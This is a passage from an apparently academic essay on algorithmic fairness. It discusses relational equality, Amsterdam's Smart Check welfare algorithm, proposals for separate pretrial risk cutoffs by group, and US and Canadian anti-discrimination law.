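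The serfs in the dice example are still under the lord's power, however, because he chose to roll the dice and can stop whenever he likes. Similarly, if the relation that matters is between citizens and migrants, as Branford says, software is just another means by which citizens exercise power over migrants. Branford anticipates this reply and answers that software would still hide the people behind the decision. That is a serious worry, but it means that replacing the officer changes the unequal relation without removing it. The applicant no longer depends on one officer's mood, but also loses the chance to persuade that officer and remains subject to rules that other people made.

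The objection about human attention is harder to assess. An officer ticking boxes on a form also sees a reduced version of the applicant, as Branford's criticism of current practice implies. Branford's claims about what AI cannot understand rely largely on sources from 2020 to 2024, and language models have since become much better at discussing a person's particular circumstances. But even if software understood an applicant's story perfectly, the applicant could still want an answer from someone responsible for the decision. Branford allows for limited uses, such as catching officers' mistakes, but warns that officers may defer too readily to the software.

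Borders are also a difficult case for Pettit's theory. He says in a footnote that a state refusing someone entry does not dominate them in any straightforward sense, because it is not imposing its laws on them in the usual way. If so, rejected applicants may have to base their complaint on unequal power or disregard instead. A state could give them reasons, an appeal and a chance to correct their records, whether an officer or a program makes the decision, but giving them a say in the rules would require a much larger political change.

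### When discretion is the greater danger

Some philosophers think rule by algorithm could reduce domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that AI threatens freedom but also summarises the opposing case by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram. They point out that algorithms have no will of their own, are unaffected by hunger, pride or bad moods, and leave officials less discretion in applying the law.

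The point about will is weak for the same reason as the dice example, since people with wills choose the algorithm. The point about discretion is much better. A caseworker with a hundred files and no supervision can turn down a claimant for being rude. If the office instead has to follow a published formula based on facts that claimants can check, staff will find it much harder to punish that claimant, and she can work out in advance what she is entitled to. People whom officials already dislike could gain a lot of freedom from this.

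However, the same change gives more power to whoever writes the formula. Fifty caseworkers may resist or soften a harsh new policy, but a manager with a central system can apply it to every claimant by changing one number. Lazar similarly says that AI increases the degree, scope and concentration of power. Sparks and Jayaram accept that automation reduces domination only under the right conditions. In their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide loans, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge decisions and the algorithm doesn't just carry out its creators' wishes.

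The Dutch scandal provides evidence for both sides. The risk model was secret, unlike a published rule, and officials had far too much freedom to label parents as culpable. But the all-or-nothing repayments came from a strict reading of the law that allowed no leniency, and parents would have been better off if officials had had more discretion over repayments. One compromise is to let officials depart from a published rule only in the claimant's favour. Officials could still be lenient only to people like themselves, so the office would also have to record each exception and let outsiders check who benefits.

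## Judging whether a disparity reflects an unjust hierarchy

An outsider who checks a benefits office's records may find that officials make fewer exceptions for one group than for another, but this does not show that a hierarchy is responsible. Jain and colleagues quote Green's concession that people disagree about which inequalities are unjust and about what evidence is enough to prove that a social hierarchy exists. Anyone who alleges relational harm therefore has to defend both a causal claim and a moral one, and outcome data do not settle either of them.

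### Two assumptions about the data

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the *construct space*, the traits on which an ideal decision would depend (such as a college applicant's ability), from the *observed space*, the measurements of those traits (such as test scores). Nobody can see the construct space, so designers have to make assumptions about it.

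One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that people's records differ about as much as the people do. If so, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that every group has nearly the same spread of the true trait. If so, a college can avoid discrimination by giving the groups similar outcomes, as statistical parity requires.

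Suppose 60 percent of group A's applicants pass an entrance test and 40 percent of group B's do. If a college trusts the test and admits everyone who passes, its admissions will be biased if the test is. Another college might assume the groups are equally prepared and admit the same share of each. If A's applicants are in fact better prepared, that college turns some of them away in favour of less prepared applicants from B, which Friedler and colleagues count as discrimination against A.

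"We're all equal" can be a factual claim that the groups are equally able and the test is wrong, or a moral claim that the groups differ for reasons outside their control, such as bad schools, and the college should treat them as equal anyway. Both claims lead to the same mathematics but need different evidence. Showing that a test question misleads one group supports the factual claim, while showing that the group's schools lack money supports only the moral one. Whether to treat the groups as equal also depends on what the college is trying to measure. It might trust test scores as a measure of ability at 18 but reject them as a measure of potential at birth.

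*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies simpler versions of both assumptions to reoffending, and points out that the true rates typically can't be measured. Green's view combines the two assumptions, since it treats much of the gap in reoffending as real but unjust. The assumptions help to state such a disagreement precisely, but not to resolve it.

### Measuring places as well as people

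Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, propose looking for injustice in people's surroundings. They define a *social determinant* by three conditions:

1. It describes a context, such as a neighbourhood, institution or policy, and not an individual.
2. It varies between contexts largely because of social forces, such as public investment.
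3. If it is an average over people, nobody drew the boundaries of the area according to those people's characteristics.

School funding per pupil meets all three conditions. Race does not, because it belongs to a person. A ZIP code is only a postal label, so it can't itself be improved, but it can stand in for real conditions that a government can improve, such as local schools and air quality.

Comparisons by race and sex hide differences between richer and poorer areas within each group. In California, the median income of Black women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. This comparison is partly circular because the deprivation index is based in part on local incomes. There is better evidence from a health system in the United States, where white women in poorer areas had their first breast cancer screening more than three years later, on average, than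 white women in richer areas, even though the system applied the same guideline everywhere.

Tang and colleagues suggest checking *social determinant parity*, which compares outcomes across levels of deprivation or access to services. They also argue that correcting for race alone can create new injustice. In their model of college admissions, applicants' preparation depends only on whether they come from a rich or a poor region, and the college reserves places for a minority concentrated in the poor region.

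Suppose 250 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and the college reserves 75 of its 200 places for them. It admits 30 percent of the minority and 16.7 percent of everyone else. If those shares are the same in both regions, a majority applicant from the poor region has to be in its top 16.7 percent, while a minority applicant from the rich region has to be in its top 30 percent. When the poor region's schools are very bad, its top 16.7 percent may have lower scores than the rich region's top 30 percent. As the schools improve, the majority applicant from the poor region eventually faces a higher cutoff than the minority applicant from the rich region. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox because the quota does this damage more readily as conditions get fairer.

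The paradox arises only if the college admits the same share of each group from both regions. If the college instead set a single cutoff for each group, majority applicants from the poor region would face the higher cutoff however bad their schools were. Either way, a remedy based on race can miss people of another race who went to the same underfunded school.

### Evidence in a world without the injustice

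*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) starts with two imaginary police systems. One sends patrols to places where past crimes cluster. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to find crimes as they happen. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods and have higher false positive rates there. Both also add the burdens of policing to the effects of earlier wrongs, so Hellman's principle does not distinguish between them, yet the camera system seems less unfair.

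Loi and colleagues explain the difference by what would happen in a just society. Cameras would still show where a crime was taking place, but past crime would be a much poorer guide to future crime if segregation and disinvestment had never concentrated it. Their test has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
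3. If it is, imagine a similar world without it.
4. Ask whether the evidence would still be informative there. If so, it passes.

Evidence of past thefts at a busy station does not reflect an unjust hierarchy, because crowds attract pickpockets in any society. When evidence does reflect one, Loi and colleagues advise more caution about using it to impose burdens, but see an additional reason to use it to direct help. For example, a hospital should hesitate to refuse someone a scarce drug on the grounds that their unstable housing makes it hard to store, but could use the same information to offer them a place to store it.

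Nobody can observe the just world, but Loi and colleagues argue that reasonable confidence about it is enough. We can be fairly sure that eyewitnesses would still be useful in a just society, and that ZIP codes would lose most of their value for predicting who repays a loan. Their test also avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism of counterfactuals about race, because it removes an unjust process without changing anyone's race.

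The test is less helpful for criminal records, which matter most in pretrial decisions. Loi and colleagues think the link between earlier convictions and future crime "could well disappear" in a society without discrimination, whereas Eidelson expects criminal history to remain a useful predictor in a just society. Loi and colleagues also group the Public Safety Assessment with tools that rely on factors such as address and employment, but its nine factors include neither. The test's result for this tool therefore depends heavily on what one believes about criminal history, and courts have no data from a just society to settle the disagreement.

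### One lender, two tests

Suppose a lender uses postcodes to predict who will repay. Decades ago, banks refused mortgages in one district because most of its residents belonged to group B, a practice known in the United States as *redlining*. The lender now approves 40 percent of applicants from that district and 80 percent from a well-off district, whatever their group.

| | Deprived district | Well-off district | Both districts |
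| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants from group A | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Applicants from group B | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Group A approved | 80 | 640 | 720 (72%) |
| Group B approved | 320 | 160 | 480 (48%) |

An auditor who follows Tang and colleagues would first replace the postcode with the conditions it stands for, such as the level of investment in each district. Approval rates differ by 40 percentage points between those levels, compared with 24 points between the groups. Within each district the two groups have the same approval rate, so the whole gap between them comes from where people live. The lender could close that gap by approving 70 percent of group B applicants in the deprived district, but the 200 group A applicants who live there would still have a 40 percent chance of approval.

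The auditor still has not shown that anything is unjust, since the same table could describe a district that is poor because its only mine ran out of coal. Tang and colleagues require a determinant to have social causes, but social causes are not always unjust, so the auditor also needs the history of the banks to judge whether the disparity is.

Loi and colleagues start from that history. If the postcode predicts default because families who could not get mortgages have no property to fall back on when they lose a job, that mechanism is part of the injustice. If the banks had lent fairly, the postcode would probably be of little use for predicting default. The postcode therefore fails the test, and the lender has a reason not to use it to refuse loans and an extra reason to use it to offer more flexible repayments.

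Now suppose people in the district default because floods regularly damage their homes. Floods would have the same effect in a just world, so the postcode passes the test. But if group B lives on the flood plain because of redlining, the gap in lending still reflects a hierarchy. Loi and colleagues accept a similar medical case, in which a drug works less well for people with diabetes and injustice has made diabetes more common in some communities. Their test assesses the evidence, so passing it makes using that evidence easier to defend but doesn't show that the resulting disparity is free of injustice.

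### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to pick out welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer and more accurate investigations, and after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal it also wanted to show that it could avoid discrimination. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of existing investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Investigations can involve demands for bank records and unannounced home visits.

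The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Its designers chose a type of model that people can understand. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
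| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Labelled as worth investigating | 47.0% | 59.7% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is a weaker standard than equalising false positive rates. If that share had fallen to 13.7 percent for non-Dutch applicants and nothing else about the groups had changed, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch applicant.

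To reduce the gap, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases worth investigating counted for less if the applicant's nationality was non-Western and for more if it was Western, and they did the opposite for cases with nothing to find. In effect, the city decided that the model should not learn the whole gap in the labels. It did not have to say which of two reasons justified this. The labels could have been wrong, since staff had applied them subjectively, which is the factual version of "we're all equal". Or the difference could have been real but unfair to use, which is the moral version.

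The correction worked on the city's earlier test data, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the gap between the two groups widened in the share of flags that were wrong. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents, whose rate was already higher, and other people also widened.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. One likely reason for the rise is that more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher cutoff could have reduced the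 number of flags, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model appeared to do better than the old method and that false positives fell. The journalists worked from totals that the city supplied, and they report that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results. They also say that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two could not be compared directly. The claims about performance are therefore uncertain, but in both accounts the city could not rule out discrimination.

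### What welfare recipients objected to

The city had presented the plan in 2021 to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It objected to the use of age as a risk factor, which the designers then removed. It also thought the project lacked democratic control, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check looked for serious mistakes as well as fraud, so the 3 percent figure understates what it might have found, but the objection about proportion doesn't depend on the exact number.

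Members also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists that benefits lag behind the cost of living and that recipients feel distrusted by officials. Equal error rates would not have resolved these complaints, which are about recipients' relationship with the city.

Alderman Rutger Groot Wassink stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of avoiding unintended discrimination. If the error rates had stayed equal, the project would probably have continued over the council's objections, as it had since 2022. The city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It treated both patterns as bias, although it is hard to name a hierarchy in Amsterdam that places Dutch nationals below foreigners. A few weeks later the mayor and aldermen proposed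 abolishing the Participation Council, and the city council then decided to repeal the ordinance it was based on (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to think about such objections in advance. Article 27 of the Act, adopted in 2024, applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe:

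- how they will use it, for how long and how often
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harms it could do to them
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if the harms occur, including how they will handle complaints

They must then report the results to the authority that supervises the market. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits, so a system like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk.

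These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as welfare, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

An assessment of Smart Check would have had to mention the risk of needless investigations, but it might not have raised the Participation Council's other objections. The Act's preamble says that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 does not require it. The article's list also does not include whether an agency should score applicants at all. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, Amsterdam had already carried out a human rights assessment and a data protection assessment. The objections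 became public because the city also consulted people who lived on benefits. An agency that consults them can still go ahead despite their objections.

### Who decides which disparities are acceptable

Narayanan thinks that much of the debate about fair algorithms is based on a category error. Fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, which includes the organisation, its staff, the people they judge and the society around them. We can learn little about how that system treats people from the algorithm's statistical properties.

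After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, which an audit of the scores alone would not have revealed.

"Category error" is still too strong if it means that an algorithm's error rates are irrelevant to fairness. A faulty brake is evidence that a car is unsafe, even though safety is a property of the whole car. Amsterdam learned that its caseworkers were biased only by comparing them with a model, using the same statistics. The textbook Narayanan co-wrote treats fairness metrics as diagnostics. The category-error argument works best against people who treat a good result as proof that a system is just.

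Narayanan also argues that some disputes about disparity belong to democratic politics. In 2016 Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose where to offer free same-day delivery, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the areas it chose. Narayanan considers this unjust because it perpetuates racial inequality, but does not think scholars can settle how much of the country's past injustice Amazon has to repair, since they can invent a criterion to support almost any answer. The public will resist the result if it rejects the values behind the criterion, and redistribution is unpopular in the United States. Narayanan therefore thinks scholars should try to change public opinion rather than bypass it.

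A majority may approve of the hierarchy, since people who benefit from it or have absorbed its stereotypes may see the disparity as natural. In Amsterdam, about 35,000 of more than 900,000 residents receive welfare, so the others can easily outvote them. If a disparity is acceptable whenever most voters accept it, people at the bottom of a hierarchy cannot be right to object until they have persuaded those above them.

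Narayanan's practical argument still holds despite this worry, because officials will struggle to sustain a policy that most people reject, however just it is. The claim about authority needs a limit. Anderson and Young value democracy partly because it lets people govern themselves as equals, so a majority undermines its own claim to decide when it votes to keep some citizens in an inferior position. Courts can enforce that limit, but in the childcare benefits scandal they failed the parents for years, as did parliament.

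This suggests leaving some questions to voters and not others. Equals can reasonably disagree about how much a city or a company should spend on repairing a disparity that others created, and a vote is a fair way to settle it. But before the vote, welfare applicants need a secure answer on whether officials may demean them, or investigate them without giving reasons or hearing an appeal, because without one they do not take part in the vote as equals.

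## Scoring groups differently to correct for hierarchy

If a county concludes that its racial gap in detention reflects an unjust hierarchy, it could correct for that hierarchy in the risk score. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Marilyn Zhang argues that wherever courts use pretrial scores, relational equality requires either slightly lower scores for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same record, or a more lenient cutoff for Black defendants. She does not defend the tools themselves, and thinks abolishing pretrial detention may be fairer still.

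### Concentrated and compounded injustice

Zhang describes two ways a tool can be equally accurate for two groups and still be unjust to one. It *concentrates* injustice when the more harmful errors fall mostly on one group. COMPAS does this because it is about equally accurate for Black and white defendants but gives Black defendants more false positives, which can deprive people of their freedom. The harm can also start before any error occurs, because people who know that a surveillance system is more likely to mistake them for criminals may restrict where they go.

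A tool *compounds* injustice when the same error does more damage to one group because of injustices that group already suffers. Zhang takes the term from Hellman but, unlike Hellman, is concerned with how much damage a decision does, regardless of the reason for the decision.

| | Just society | Unjust society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal error rates | No injustice between groups | Compounded injustice |
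| Higher false positive rate for Black defendants | Concentrated injustice | Both |

Zhang puts COMPAS in the bottom right cell. Equalising its error rates would move it up a row, but a false positive would still do more harm in Black communities.

Zhang therefore judges a score by its effect on the capabilities that, in Anderson's theory, people need to relate as equals. Detention takes many of these away from the defendant. It also affects other people in the neighbourhood, especially where many adults are already in jail or prison, and in the United States those neighbourhoods are disproportionately Black. Releasing someone who then shoplifts does not usually have comparable effects. Zhang concludes that the fairest tool would detain fewer Black defendants, even if that made it somewhat less accurate. This would hold even if the arrest data were unbiased. Even if its predictions were perfect,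 the fairest tool would still release some Black defendants who were about to commit minor crimes.

Zhang's evidence covers health, work and citizenship. One study found more mental illness in neighbourhoods with high incarceration, even among residents who had never been incarcerated. Detained defendants plead guilty almost three times as fast as others, and a conviction makes it harder to find work. When many adults move back and forth between a neighbourhood and prison, this weakens the churches and associations through which people hear about jobs. People awaiting trial in jail keep the right to vote but often cannot get the forms they need. Their detention also strengthens the stereotype that links Black people with crime.

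These findings support the claim that detention is harmful and that heavily incarcerated neighbourhoods suffer. But the argument also depends on each additional detention doing more damage where many people are already locked up, and none of the findings Zhang reports measures that. This is plausible for child care, since a street that has lost one parent can cope with losing another more easily than a street that has lost ten. It is less plausible for stigma, which may be worse where going to jail is unusual.

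### An example with two cutoffs

Suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and group A has long ranked below group B in a social hierarchy. The score estimates a defendant's chance of committing an offence if released, and it is equally reliable for both groups.

| Score | Defendants in group A | Defendants in group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 200 | 400 |
| 20% | 200 | 300 |
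| 30% | 200 | 100 |
| 40% | 200 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |

The court now detains everyone who scores 30 percent or more. It could raise the cutoff to 40 percent for group A alone, or for everyone. In the next table, "wrongly detained" people are those who would not have offended. Each offender is assumed to commit one offence.

| | 30% for both groups | 40% for A, 30% for B | 40% for both groups |
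| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detained, group A | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Detained, group B | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Wrongly detained, group A | 360 | 220 | 220 |
| Wrongly detained, group B | 180 | 180 | 110 |
| Expected offences, group A | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Expected offences, group B | 100 | 100 | 130 |
| Expected offences, total | 160 | 220 | 250 |

Separate cutoffs free 200 people in group A, of whom 140 would not have offended, but lead to 60 more offences. Group A's false positive rate falls from 51 to 31 percent, while group B's stays at 23 percent. Zhang does not aim to equalise these rates, so the remaining gap does not count against the proposal. The proposal's merit depends on whether detention harms group A enough to justify the higher cutoff.

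Let p be a defendant's chance of offending, h the harm an offence does, and d the harm that detention does to the defendant and everyone else it affects. Detention prevents more harm than it causes when

p × h > d, or p > d/h.

If 30 percent is the right cutoff for group B, 40 percent is right for group A only if d/h is a third higher for group A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Long defends separate thresholds on similar grounds. He thinks fairness requires giving equal weight to the harm from errors for each group, so the thresholds should differ when that harm differs.

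Zhang treats lowering a group's scores and moving its cutoff as two ways of doing the same thing. Both would free the same people, but with lowered scores a judge might see 30 percent, for example, when the actual risk was 40 percent. Lowering scores therefore violates sufficiency, which the philosopher Brian Hedden considers necessary for fairness. Because separate cutoffs preserve sufficiency, a court that wants to be lenient should openly move the cutoff instead.

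### The victims of additional crime

The 60 additional offences have victims, many of whom probably live near the released defendants. Zhang replies that most pretrial reoffending is minor. In Washington, D.C., only 1 percent of released defendants committed a violent offence before trial. But that figure covers people the city already releases, so it is a poor guide to the riskier defendants a lenient cutoff would add.

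Zhang also points out that detention can make people more likely to offend later. Green cites a 2018 study by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, which found that detention reduces crime in the short term but increases it afterwards, with no net effect. If that were true of the 200 people in the example, the 60 offences before trial would be offset by about 60 fewer later. But this would apply equally to group B, so it is a better argument for a higher cutoff for everyone than for separate cutoffs.

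By the same formula, the argument could fail if offences also do more harm in group A's neighbourhoods. They may do so if police neglect those neighbourhoods, because victims get less help. If both d and h are a third higher in group A, the right cutoff is 30 percent again. Zhang accepts that relational equality would not justify releasing so many dangerous people that residents no longer felt safe, and leaves the balance between fairness and safety to local democratic decisions. A county could reduce the conflict by using the same cutoff for everyone for violence and the lenient one only for other risks. The Public Safety Assessment already scores violence separately.

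### Similar people, different treatment

Under separate cutoffs, a court can jail a defendant from group B and release one from group A even though each has a 30 percent chance of offending. Zhang replies that substantive justice can allow different treatment of people whose records look alike. One could add that the two defendants differ in a way that matters if jailing the one from group A does more harm.

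That reply holds only to the extent that race matches the harm. A white father on a street where half the men are in prison has the same claim to leniency but does not get it, while a Black lawyer from a wealthy suburb that has lost few people to jail does. The benefits could therefore go to the least disadvantaged members of the group. The 400 people in group A with the highest scores stay in jail, and they may include those whom the hierarchy has harmed most.

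Zhang can partly answer the point about the lawyer, because jailing any Black defendant may reinforce the stereotype about crime. For the other harms, a cutoff based on a neighbourhood's incarceration rate fits the argument better than one based on race. It would include the white father and leave out the lawyer. Zhang allows that the details should vary by city and may cover other communities. A neighbourhood cutoff would not help the defendants with the highest scores, who would stay in jail under any cutoff that didn't release everyone.

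Green, drawing on Anderson and Minow, warns that special treatment can also stigmatise people. If a court announces that Black defendants get a more generous cutoff, some people will take this to mean that Black defendants are more dangerous than others. Detention stigmatises people too, and Zhang offers no evidence about which effect is larger. The court's stated reason would matter, as it did in the letters from Anderson's State Equality Board. A court could explain the cutoff without calling anyone inferior, for example by saying that "this neighbourhood has already lost too many people to jail".

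Judges may also undo the correction, although Zhang assumes for simplicity that the algorithm's decision is final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alex Albright's finding that judges were more likely to override a risk tool's recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black. Judges who think the adjusted cutoff is too generous could override it in the same way, and a county would have to track their decisions as well as the scores to detect this.

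Green makes a different objection, that adjusting thresholds leaves the institution intact and people are still jailed on the basis of a formula's prediction. Green also argues that risk tools make preventive detention look legitimate, and an adjustment for race could add to that impression. Zhang deliberately asks only what a court should do while it uses such scores. The two positions are compatible, since a county can change a cutoff this month and work on ending or narrowing detention over several years. But if the county presents the new cutoff as having made detention fair, Green's worry about legitimacy is justified.

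### Disparate treatment and the admissions ruling

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from *disparate impact*. According to National Law Review, disparate impact occurs when a neutrally worded policy affects people disproportionately, even with no apparent intent to discriminate. Green links the ban on disparate treatment to *formal equality*, the rule that like cases deserve like treatment, and links disparate impact law, in part, to *substantive equality*, which aims to remove hierarchies between groups.

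A separate cutoff for Black defendants is disparate treatment. Congress banned cutoffs that differ by race in employment tests in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A criminal court is a government body, so the Constitution's equal protection clause applies to it. The court would need a compelling reason to classify people by race, and would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

In 2022 Zhang considered it unclear whether the law required pretrial tools to ignore race. A year later the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It held that the universities' goals were too vague to measure and that their programmes disadvantaged some applicants because of race, relied on stereotypes and had no clear end. It also repeated that discrimination in society at large does not justify racial classifications, although a government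 may sometimes use them to remedy specific violations of the law.

The ruling concerned universities, but its reasoning is a serious obstacle to Zhang's proposal. Zhang justifies the adjustment by pointing to injustice across American society, and it would last as long as that injustice did. It would also keep some white defendants in jail who would be released if they were Black. A county that proved its own police had made unlawful arrests might have a better defence, but probably only for a remedy tied to those arrests.

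### What disparate impact law can do

According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the theory of disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The power company required diplomas and test scores that disproportionately excluded Black workers, and it could not show that these requirements were related to the jobs. Congress wrote the theory into employment law in 1991. A worker has to show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but it still loses if it refuses an equally useful alternative that causes a smaller disparity.

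The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures offer a rule of thumb for the first step. If one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the higher group's, the gap generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another pass a test, the lower rate is two-thirds of the higher, which is below the threshold. The rule resembles statistical parity, except that failing it only starts an inquiry.

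Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), thinks this inquiry suits automated hiring. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that the central question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Asking this would expose a video interview whose scores change when an applicant puts on glasses. It would do much less about an accurate test of skills that one group had no fair chance to learn, because the employer can show that the job requires them. Even vigorous enforcement would therefore leave in place many disparities produced by hierarchy.

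### The federal retreat since 2025

Federal enforcement has become much weaker. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise disparate impact claims. That September the EEOC told its investigators to close every pending charge based on disparate impact (Dorsey & Whitney, 2025). In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes. Many courts and police forces receive such funding. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private individuals from suing under those rules, so the rules no longer give anyone a way to challenge a court's risk tool for its impact alone.

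Other agencies followed in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped using disparate impact in lending cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) dropped it in June. The Education Department dropped it in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The next day the health department removed it from its Title VI rules, effective immediately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. That removal weakens one way to challenge medical algorithms such as the one that used cost as a proxy for need.

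The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further in June, advising the EEOC that the agency's reading of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The department says the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination, since an employer that fears liability for unequal results may hire by race to avoid them. The Supreme Court faced this problem in 2009, after New Haven discarded a firefighter promotion exam because of its racial results. The Court ruled against the city but left the constitutional question open. Justice Antonin Scalia warned at the time that the "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

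Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the EEOC voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record. The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the DOJ's opinion neither amends the employment statute nor ends private and state-law claims. A rejected applicant can still sue an employer over a hiring algorithm, but now without help from the EEOC, which Congress created to investigate such complaints.

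A Supreme Court ruling may soon affect race-neutral substitutes for racial cutoffs as well. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that on October 19, 2026 the Court agreed to hear a case about selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Pupils qualify for a lottery by taking a standardised test, and those from more affluent schools need higher marks. Parents say the policy targets Asian American pupils, who are concentrated in those schools. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminates. If the parents win, a pretrial cutoff that varies by neighbourhood would be easier to challenge.

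A cutoff of 40 percent for everyone, shown in the last column of the example, is probably the safest option for a county. Compared with the separate cutoffs, it frees the same people in group A and another 100 in group B, but leads to 30 more offences.

### Substantive equality in Canada

Canadian constitutional law is much closer to the view Green and MacKinnon defend. In *Fraser v. Canada* (2020), three women in the national police force had shared jobs while raising children. Officers who took unpaid leave could buy back the pension credits they missed, but job-sharers could not. The rule did not mention sex, but the job-sharers were overwhelmingly women. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the rule violated the constitutional guarantee of equality and rejected the argument that the women had simply chosen to work less.

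The women did not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Under the court's test, a law breaches the guarantee if it has a disproportionate effect on a protected group and reinforces, perpetuates or worsens that group's disadvantage. Unlike separation or statistical parity, this test can produce a different result if the groups are swapped. The constitution also expressly permits programmes aimed at improving the conditions of disadvantaged groups, so a Canadian government could defend a separate cutoff on grounds that an American court would probably reject.

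Canada's bail law takes a more individual approach. Since 2019 it has required judges to pay particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous defendants, and of other defendants from vulnerable groups that are overrepresented in the criminal justice system and disadvantaged in obtaining release. A judge can therefore consider how detention would affect the defendant and their community without assuming that the effect is the same for everyone in the group.

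Claimants still need evidence. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged the risk tools the prison service used on him. The Supreme Court held that the service had broken its statutory duty to keep accurate information by not checking whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. But it rejected his constitutional equality claim because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

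## Changing the decision and the institution around it

A county that raises its cutoff, for one group or for everyone, still jails people because of what a score predicts. Green thinks reformers should ask why a high score leads to jail before they adjust the score, and proposes a method for doing this called *substantive algorithmic fairness*. It has three steps:

1. Diagnose the inequality, by asking whether disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decisions make that hierarchy worse.
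2. Choose reforms that would reduce the hierarchy or the damage it does.
3. Ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms.

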